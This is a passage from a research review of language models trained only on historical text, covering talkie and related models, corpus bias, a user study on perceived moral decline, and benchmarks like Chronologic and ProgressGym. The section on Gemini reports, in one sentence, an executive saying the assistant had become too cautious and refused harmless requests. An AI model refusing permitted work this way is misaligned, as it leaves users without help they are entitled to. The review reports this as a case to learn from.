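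These models also get too few historical facts right to explain much moral change. Luo and colleagues asked several of them about events from before their cutoff dates and used a current model to grade the answers. The chat version of talkie gave the right year and some correct detail for 34.5% of 719 events. The better version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2% of 576 events. A model that can't accurately describe a reform campaign is unlikely to explain why it succeeded, even if the model has learned the campaigners' opinions.

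### The dispute over talkie

In July 2026, Polay, Farr and Jack, two doctoral students in history and one in computer science, criticized both talkie's training text and the way its makers presented the model to the public. They argue that talkie represents the past "in the voice of its narrowest slice" because the printed record before 1931 mostly gives the views of white, male and elite writers, and talkie leaves out handwritten and non-English sources that would have widened the range of views.

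About five months before the release, Farr met Levine and Radford and asked what the corpus would include and exclude, and how they would acknowledge the gaps. She says they showed only vague interest and considered these questions outside the scope of their work at that point.

Levine and colleagues have not released talkie's training data, so Polay and colleagues had to infer its bias from the list of sources. The inference is reasonable. Luo and colleagues did publish the makeup of their corpus. Books in Harvard's collections account for 97.7% of it, and records of London's Central Criminal Court, where servants and laborers testified in their own words, account for 0.07%. Four-fifths of Kocur's text comes from one digital library in Kraków.

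The dispute is over what the models' makers should have done about the bias, which nobody involved seems to deny. Göttlich and colleagues warn that the unequal survival and digitization of texts shape every such model, and Levine and colleagues want to add other languages partly to include more perspectives.

A broader corpus might not have changed the answer about the Black professor. W. E. B. Du Bois was a professor at Atlanta University and published several well-known books before 1931, so talkie probably trained on his writing. But a chat model gives one answer at a time, usually one that its training makes likely, so a view that makes up a small part of the corpus will rarely appear. Users who wanted Du Bois's side would have to know to ask for it. Adding more testimony would help, and so would showing users how often talkie gives each answer.

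Polay and colleagues also object that a casual user may assume everyone in 1930 accepted talkie's statement about women as true. Levine and colleagues had warned in their announcement that talkie reflects the values of its training texts and can offend people. After the release, they added a second model that checks the conversation and hides some answers as "potentially inappropriate", with a button to show them. Polay and colleagues would prefer a warning that the answer is incomplete and represents a narrow perspective at best.

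Their version would be more useful for moral reasoning. A reader who sees a label like "inappropriate" learns that an opinion offends people today, but not that people also disputed it in 1930. The reader needs to know this to judge those who held the opinion. Arnett and colleagues' automatic warnings had a similar weakness.

The makers did not correct talkie's views because they wanted a model free of modern influence, and training it to reject the racism of its sources would have added some. According to Polay and colleagues, the makers described such guardrails as putting a thumb on the scale. Polay and colleagues reply that choosing the sources had already biased the model.

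Both points are fair, but they concern different uses. A researcher studying what old text teaches a model has to leave the resulting model uncorrected, and can account for bias in the sources if the model's makers document how they chose them. A member of the public chatting with "an LM from 1930" can't see how the sources were chosen.

Kocur did not suppress the models' prejudiced output, because doing so would make them less useful for historical research and because Kocur treats the prejudice as evidence that training did not sanitize what the models learned from their sources. Kocur released the models with a content statement and terms of use. But Kocur also calls such output a hazard, and recommends against offering the models to the public as an interactive system without a filter and a visible explanation.

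### How talking to talkie changed people's view of the past

Yakura and colleagues used talkie, a model trained only on text up to 1930, to study whether talking with it would weaken people's belief that morality has declined. Earlier research had found that people hold this belief, although surveys over the decades give little sign of a decline.

They recruited 240 adults in the US and Britain and randomly assigned 121 to talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5. Before learning which model they had, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. They then learned about their model and asked it a few questions. The main task was to predict its verdict and reasoning on four moral questions, with up to three attempts at each. After another short conversation, they repeated the ratings.

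The measure of perceived decline was

perceived decline = rating of people today − rating of people 100 years ago

A negative score means that the participant thinks people used to be better.

| | talkie group | GPT-5.5 group |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of people 100 years ago, before | 5.49 | 5.54 |
| Rating of people 100 years ago, after | 4.66 | 5.39 |
| Perceived decline, before | −0.80 | −0.61 |
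| Perceived decline, after | 0.07 | −0.54 |

The belief in decline shrank by 0.79 points more in the talkie group than in the GPT-5.5 group (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15). It shrank because participants thought worse of people in the past, not because they thought better of people today. After talking to talkie, they rated the two about equally.

The results depend heavily on the moral questions, which Yakura and colleagues took from old opinion polls. They started with about 420 wordings, mostly from Gallup polls, and 44 from the General Social Survey, which has tracked American attitudes since 1972. They dropped questions that asked for facts or predictions and questions that would make no sense in one of the two periods. They then chose 12 of the remaining 41, on subjects including contraception, the death penalty, interracial marriage, same-sex relations and women in high office.

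They then turned each question into an unfinished sentence with no moral words. A 1936 poll, for instance, asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. The researchers rewrote this as a sentence about such a woman taking a paid job, with one blank for a verdict and another for a reason. For each sentence, they picked one of talkie's sampled answers, favoring the verdict it gave most often. GPT-5.5 did not take a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so the researchers made it choose between two options.

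The two models took opposite sides on 10 of the 12 questions. Yakura and colleagues describe the questions as a sample of contested moral positions, not of moral topics in general. People a century ago might have answered questions about returning a lost wallet or caring for a sick neighbor much as people do today, and the models might have disagreed less on them.

The researchers also compared talkie's answers with early polls. Its usual verdict matched the public's on five of the eight Gallup questions. That is weak support, since a model choosing sides at random would have a 36% chance of matching at least five. One of the three mismatches, on abortion, may not count, because the 1962 poll asked about a specific case. All the polls also came after talkie's cutoff, some by decades, so they can't show what the public thought in 1930.

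talkie's text covers more than its last year, which may explain some of the mismatches. According to Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026), people should not mistake talkie for a model trained only on texts from 1930. In TypewriterLM's corpus, most of the text dates from between 1800 and 1900, even though the cutoff is 1913. A model like this may express opinions that were already old-fashioned at its cutoff date, and someone who used it to decide what people of 1930 could have known would excuse them too readily.

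The experiment measured participants' beliefs, which did not necessarily become more accurate. Participants rated how much people in the past had valued kindness and honesty, but they mostly questioned talkie about women's rights, race, homosexuality and immigration. Someone in 1930 could have valued kindness highly and still denied it to whole groups of people. Participants who lowered their rating for that reason may have confused how much people valued kindness with who those people thought deserved it.

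The conversations prompted some reflection on moral change. Participants in the talkie group were more likely to report that their view of the past and present had changed, but not more likely to report that they had reconsidered their own values. One participant wondered "what we believe now that future generations will find shocking". Many pressed talkie on the gap between its support for equality in general and its judgments of particular groups. Anderson found a similar flaw in Condorcet, who accepted a principle but avoided applying it.

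Those participants could find the flaw because they had modern convictions, which a model in pretraining may lack. The models also differed in more than the date of their training text, since GPT-5.5 is far more capable and has a different style, and the participants knew which kind of model they had. Yakura and colleagues measured the effect within minutes and don't know whether it lasts.

### Old views and later criticism in one model

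Models in everyday use were trained on some old text and a great deal of later writing. Betley and colleagues (2025) showed that old views can remain in such a model even if they don't normally appear in its answers. They fine-tuned a modern model to answer with outdated names for birds. It then often answered as if it were living in the nineteenth century, even when the question wasn't about birds. For example, it named the electric telegraph as a major recent invention.

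This fits the reply to the argument from imitation, that a model can learn which writers hold which views without adopting all of them. The model had evidently learned to associate the old bird names with a whole way of talking about the world, and fine-tuning on examples with no moral content was enough to bring that way of talking out. Betley and colleagues did not vary the pretraining data, so their result doesn't show whether removing old text would prevent this. The model could have learned how people wrote in the nineteenth century from modern novels and histories.

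Training a model only on past text tends to produce past views, at least on race, sex and religion. But historical-only models can't show how old text affects a model that is also trained on later criticism. When talkie generates an objection to a Black professor, the cause may be the racist text in its corpus, the lack of almost everything written since, or both.

Slavery might allow a partial test, because talkie's corpus includes the whole debate over it and 65 years of later writing. Researchers could show talkie an unfamiliar defense of slavery and an unfamiliar defense of segregation, which fewer writers had criticized in print by 1930. If talkie found the flaws only in the defense of slavery, that would suggest a model can learn from a bad argument when its corpus also includes the replies. The result would need careful interpretation, because later accounts of slavery were not always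 sounder. Ulrich B. Phillips, a leading American historian of slavery at the time, portrayed the plantation as a kind of school for the people it enslaved.

Levine and colleagues have already trained a model with the same design as talkie on modern web pages, and a more direct test could build on it. Researchers could train more models of this design on the same web text, with 5% or 20% of it replaced by old text. Some models would get the old text with its objectionable passages, and others would get it without them. Comparing these models with the web-only model and with each other would separate the effect of old text in general from the effect of the passages that filters remove.

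## Tests of whether models can reason about past moral views

A model trained only on old text can state old opinions without necessarily being able to explain who held them and why people gave them up, or judge how much to blame those who didn't. No test covers all of these abilities, but researchers have tested whether models can write as someone from a given time and place, and whether they can predict how opinions changed. None of these tests varied the amount of objectionable text in the training data, but one includes both talkie and the model of the same design trained on modern web pages.

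### Writing like someone from 1914

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. A classifier trained to date prose then estimated a date for each continuation. Most looked like twenty-first-century text.

The researchers compared the estimated dates of the models' continuations with those of real passages from the period, on a scale where 0 means no difference. GPT-4o scored 0.31 when the prompt contained one example of period prose and 0.35 when it contained 20, so more examples did not help. Two other methods came much closer to the real passages. GPT-1914, a small model trained from scratch on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002 after fine-tuning on about 2,000 passages from the period.

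A date classifier probably responds mainly to style, so the team also asked human experts to judge models' answers. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently at the time. One subject was beriberi, a vitamin deficiency that doctors then often blamed on a fungus. Other passages described places outside Europe and tended to include generalizations about race. Models then answered questions based on the passages. The experts judged 48% of GPT-4o-mini's answers plausible for 1914, 64% of GPT-4o's and 80% of those from a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini.

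The experts found this difficult and agreed only 79% of the time. One hard question was "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" Anyone testing how well models understand past moral views will face the same problem, because even scholars of a period can't easily say how prejudiced a typical answer would have been.

In an easier test, experts saw four unlabeled answers and had to pick the one from a real source. They picked the real one 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and GPT-4o-mini's 4%. The fine-tuned model's answers were therefore fairly convincing, but much less so than the real ones.

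Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that simulating historical perspectives reliably may require pretraining on text from the period. However, the experts never rated GPT-1914's answers, so the conclusion is based on the shortcomings of the other methods. GPT-1914's writing was also less coherent than GPT-4o's.

### A question about Macaulay

In *Chronologic*, the same group (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) later built a much larger test, with 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. The texts include diaries, trial records, textbooks, the autobiography of a man who had been enslaved, and books published in Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo. Each question describes the kind of source the answer should resemble, because people in 1876 disagreed with each other as much as people do now.

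For some questions, the model must supply a missing sentence, and for others a fact, a calculation, a line of dialogue or a short passage on a subject. Sixty-two of the questions test whether a model will say that people at the time couldn't have known the answer. One is about the advantages of a ferrite rod antenna from the viewpoint of a 1924 radio handbook, although such antennas did not exist until the 1940s. A model must also avoid assuming later knowledge when it judges past conduct, so that it doesn't blame a surgeon of 1840 for ignoring germs.

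One of the more political questions is how central Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the emergence of Western education in India. Macaulay, a British official, argued in his Minute of 1835 that the colonial government should support education in English. He ranked a single shelf of a good European library above all the literature of India and Arabia.

The model has to answer as Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist who published a history of education under the East India Company in 1922. Basu argued that Indians themselves had taken the lead, since the Hindu College existed long before Macaulay wrote. One of the wrong answers, taken from an 1882 report by a colonial government commission, credits Macaulay with deciding the dispute against the Orientalists, who favored teaching in languages such as Sanskrit and Arabic.

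There are two ways to score a model on this question. The first is to calculate the probability the model assigns to Basu's answer and to each wrong answer, averaging the log probabilities of the tokens so that long and short answers are comparable. The model gets the question right if Basu's answer scores highest. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide.

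The second method lets the model write its own answer. A judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compares that answer with Basu's and with each of the wrong ones, and the results give it a strength θ, much as winning and losing gives a chess player a rating:

P(answer a beats answer b) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_b − θ_a))

Underwood and colleagues convert these strengths to a scale on which the average genuine answer scores 90 out of 100. They use a simpler pass-or-fail comparison for most of the questions with one clear answer.

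A model that does well on the Macaulay question can identify what an Indian nationalist would have stressed in 1922. That is part of reasoning about moral change, but neither method tests whether Basu was right. His claim and the commission's could both be true, because Indians could have founded a college before Macaulay changed government policy.

A model could get full marks without noticing either this or the contempt in Macaulay's remark about the bookshelf. To test moral reasoning, the question would need a second part in which the model explains what each account leaves out and why a colonial commission and a nationalist might have told the story differently.

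### What talkie's web-trained twin shows

The table gives the percentage of questions that models answered correctly when Underwood and colleagues scored them by probability. The middle column covers questions that ask for a short passage suited to a particular context.

| Model | Missing text | Passage for a context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (base model) | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
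| talkie's web-trained twin (base model) | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| The same 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on old books | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |

The comparison between talkie and its twin is the most informative one here because, according to Yakura and colleagues, the two have the same architecture and training budget. Talkie's lead therefore most likely comes from its training text. This is good evidence that training on a period's writing helps a model predict what people of that period would write.

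The two collections differ in age, genre, subject matter and spelling, so the comparison is not evidence about objectionable text in particular. The model talkie might have scored just as well if researchers had removed every defense of slavery from its training text.

Style is another confound. Many of the answers are long enough that their wording can determine the probability a model assigns them. Underwood and colleagues give the example of an 1888 medical textbook that names the "real cause" of blood flow, where a current model writes "primary driver". A web-trained model might interpret the textbook correctly and still assign the modern phrase a higher probability. Current language models also wrote many of the wrong answers, and a web-trained model may assign their phrasing a higher probability than Basu's.

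The smaller Qwen model's results suggest that style matters a lot. Fine-tuning it on 119 old books (less than 15 million tokens) raised its score on missing text from 8.6% to 36.2% but slightly lowered its score on knowledge and inference. A dataset this small is more likely to have taught the model how people wrote than what they believed.

### When models write their own answers

Modern commercial models did much better when they could write their own answers. All three columns of scores below run from 0 to 100. The last measures how closely the style of the answers matches the requested date.

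| Model | Missing text | Passages and dialogue | Match to the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (chat version) | 6.3 | 32.9 | 87.7 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period text | 38.9 | 53.8 | 98.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 99.3 |

The published results for this method don't include talkie's twin, so they can't show whether the twin would still be at a disadvantage when writing its own answers. Low scores for talkie don't necessarily mean that it learned little about its period, because it had trouble following the instructions even for filling in a missing sentence.

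These results weaken an earlier suggestion by Underwood and colleagues that a convincing simulation may require pretraining on period text. The group now thinks the first plausible historical chatbots may come from models that reflect on what they write, not from models without knowledge of later events. If so, knowledge of later history can help a model represent earlier views. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how much old text its models were trained on, so the models' high scores don't show that a model can perform well without such text.

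Underwood and colleagues tested how much the description of the source matters by keeping the questions but swapping the descriptions, so that GPT-5.4 answered from the wrong viewpoint. Its score on passages and dialogue fell from 68.0 to 54.3, which shows that the model was using the descriptions. But it kept four-fifths of its score, and much of that probably reflects other things, such as staying on the subject and sounding old.

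The scores also depend on an automatic judge, which Underwood and colleagues checked against six human readers. Two readers shown the same pair of answers preferred the same one 67% of the time, and the readers agreed with the automatic ranking 69% of the time. A ten-point gap between two models' scores adds about five percentage points to the chance that a reader prefers the higher-scoring model's answer. At that rate, readers would prefer talkie's answer to GPT-5.6's about three times in ten.

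### Caricatures of the past

Recent models imitate period style well but tend to exaggerate whatever most clashes with today's norms. Underwood and colleagues found that models could make female characters overly pious, and that their imitations of nineteenth-century novels often had characters say "thee" and "thou" where characters in real novels of the period would not have.

A model that portrays all Victorians as pious and prejudiced commits a less obvious anachronism than one that gives a planter of 1800 modern opinions, but it can also distort moral judgment. It leaves out the Victorians who criticized these attitudes, so its users may too readily excuse those who held them.

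People can make the same mistake, though the example here is only one answer. A participant in Yakura and colleagues' experiment predicted that talkie would object to interracial marriage because of a "tainted bloodline", but talkie's objection was about harmony in marriage. The participant had guessed the verdict correctly but expected cruder reasoning.

A model that caricatures a past view may still have the relevant knowledge. When Underwood and colleagues had reasoning models choose between a genuine answer and one of their own poor ones, the models picked the genuine answer 71% to 84% of the time. Models can recognize a convincing answer more reliably than they can write one, so a multiple-choice test would overestimate how well they can write from a past perspective.

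### Anachronism added after pretraining

In February 2024, Google temporarily stopped Gemini, its AI assistant, from generating images of people. Users who asked for historical scenes had received pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from 1943, and of American founders who were not white. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior Google executive, said the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where that was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

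Missing data probably did not cause the anachronism, since pictures of white founders and white German soldiers are extremely common. It apparently came from an adjustment meant to counter image generators' tendency to show mostly white people. The case involved portraying the past rather than judging it, but similar tuning could lead a language model to give a slaveholder tolerant opinions. Researchers who find such an answer should test the base model before attributing it to data filtering.

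The text experiments also show that post-training can change a model's scores, even when the pretraining is the same. It lowered talkie's probability-based score on knowledge and inference from 44.0% to 25.1% and raised its score for writing passages and dialogue from 12.6 to 32.9.

In the 2025 study, some models included a disclaimer in up to a fifth of their answers, such as a remark that people in 1914 did not yet know something. No writer in 1914 would have said that, and the disclaimers probably come from post-training.

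Instructions can have a similar effect without any training. Swapping the descriptions in *Chronologic* made GPT-5.4's answers fit their periods less well. Companies often give their assistants instructions that users can't see, so a test of a finished product can't easily separate the effects of pretraining data, post-training and instructions.

### Predicting old survey answers

A model that understands how moral views changed should be able to estimate what people thought in years when nobody asked them. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) tested something close to this using General Social Survey data on 68,846 Americans and 3,699 questions from 1972 to 2021. Each round of the survey included only some of the questions. The one on whether same-sex couples should have the right to marry, for example, was first asked in 2008.

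Kim and Lee hid all the answers to some questions in some years and trained a model to predict whether each respondent had agreed. A language model, Alpaca-7B, turned the wording of each question into numbers. The rest of the system learned the characteristics of each respondent and each year from the survey answers.

Accuracy here is the chance that, given one randomly chosen person who agreed and one who disagreed, the model assigns a higher probability of agreement to the person who agreed. Guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.862 overall, and 0.842 when the hidden year came before every year for which it had seen answers to the question. It scored 0.701 on questions for which it had seen no answers.

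The first two scores, though impressive, don't show that the model had learned how opinions change. When Kim and Lee scrambled the information about respondents, accuracy fell from 0.857 to 0.720, but scrambling the years lowered it only to 0.849. The model relied mostly on each person's answers to other questions and hardly at all on when they gave them. It could predict that a particular person in 1990 would oppose same-sex marriage without representing why the country's opinion later changed.

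The score on unseen questions better measures what the language model itself contributes, and it is much lower. Alpaca-7B is a small model from 2023, so a current model might do better.

### Nine centuries of values

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to test how well a model can keep up with moral change over a much longer period. They worry that AI assistants trained on today's preferences will reinforce today's moral mistakes, and they want training methods that draw on how values changed in the past.

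"ProgressGym: Alignment with a Millennium of Moral Progress" uses 38 gigabytes of text, nearly all of it in English, written between 1221 and 2022. It includes two versions of Meta's Llama 3 for each of the nine centuries, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, fine-tuned on that century's text. These 18 models stand in for the people of each century.

To measure a model's values, they used 5,104 questions, many of them about a choice. In one, a student who missed a graded assignment can accept the result or invent a family tragedy. The probabilities that a model gives to the answers are combined into 19 numbers, which represent things like its aversion to deceiving people, its loyalty to a group and its preference for a traditional worldview. If u and v are the lists of numbers for two models, then

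similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Two lists with the same proportions have a similarity of 1.

The framework sets three tasks for an AI model as it moves through the centuries:

- **Following:** The AI learns the preferences of each century's stand-in and scores points for having similar values. The maximum is 8.
- **Predicting:** The AI also scores points for resembling the stand-ins for later centuries. The maximum is 45.
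- **Co-evolving:** The AI's answers help train the stand-in for the public, and the score depends on how close the public comes to the values of later centuries. The maximum is again 45.

Qiu and colleagues compared a simpler approach, which retrains the AI on each century's preferences, with one that projects past changes forward and trains the AI on the projection. If one century's stand-in prefers answer A (+1) and the next prefers answer B (−1), a straight line through those values gives −3 for the following century, so the AI trains on that pair three times, with B as the better answer. The calculation does not include people's reasons for changing their minds.

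Projection did not help much. With DPO, retraining on current preferences scored 7.03 on following and 31.7 on predicting. The straight-line projection scored 6.95 and 31.3, and the curved projection scored 6.68 and 30.1. The curved projection had the best score on co-evolving, 38.96, but retraining on current preferences with another method reached 38.65. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory, and they ran the tasks only on the smaller models.

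The stand-ins also may not represent their centuries well. Their answers to some basic moral questions were similar across all nine centuries, so an AI could score well on those questions while hardly changing. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable, but the similarity could also arise because every stand-in began as the same modern model. When asked about God and the king, the thirteenth-century model answered as a modern encyclopedia would: "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God". Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the stand-ins' ability to reflect historical trends in values seems limited.

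The training text had problems too. Another language model, Mistral-7B, cleaned it and translated older English into modern English, which could have changed how the text expressed people's views. One published sample, dated 1269, still contains a modern transcriber's note. Another, dated 1831, is an abridgment of a work by the philosopher Lord Kames, who died in 1782.

A more basic objection is that two of the tasks measure progress by similarity to later centuries, even though opinions can also get worse. If a century became more hostile to some group, an AI would score points for predicting and adopting that hostility. Buchanan and Powell, like Anderson, would want to know what caused a change before calling it progress, but *ProgressGym* doesn't examine the causes.

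Qiu and colleagues also admit that projecting trends is a poor way to anticipate new moral concepts, which they think have been a major force in moral progress. For example, projecting answers to old questions would not have produced the idea of sexual harassment. Little later work seems to use or criticize *ProgressGym*.

### Judging people in the past

No published test appears to check models' judgments of historical people for what historians call presentism, which is judging the past by present-day standards. Existing tests do cover some of the historical knowledge a model would need. *Large Language Models' Expert-Level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on facts about 600 past societies. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-6 Astra scored 96% on the knowledge questions in *Chronologic*,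 but those questions come largely from old textbooks and reference books and are probably much easier.

The rules that Yakura and colleagues used to score people's guesses about talkie could form part of a better test. A guess earned 5 points if it gave the right verdict for essentially the right reason, 3 if the verdict was right but the reason was different or missing, and 1 if it took the opposite side. In a trial with 60 guesses, three human raters were always within a point of each other. Researchers could use the same rules to score a model's predictions of what real authors argued in documents it had not seen. A model that predicted only which side an author took would score lower than one that also predicted the author's reasoning.

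To test for presentism, researchers could describe the same act twice, changing only what the person had been able to learn. In one version, a Virginia planter in 1800 has never heard anyone question slavery. In the other, he has read an antislavery pamphlet and discussed it with a neighbor who freed the people he enslaved. For each version, the model would rate from 0 to 10 how wrong it was to keep people enslaved and how much the planter was to blame.

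The wrongness rating should be the same in both versions, but on an account like Fricker's, the blame rating should be higher in the second. A model that blamed both planters equally would fail to account for what they could have known. One that rated slavery as less wrong in the first version would treat an excuse for the planter as a defense of slavery.

A harder version of the test would replace the short description with letters and newspapers from the planter's county, so the model would have to infer what he had probably heard. This version would be more likely to reveal a difference between models trained with and without objectionable historical text, because the short descriptions already state all the relevant facts.
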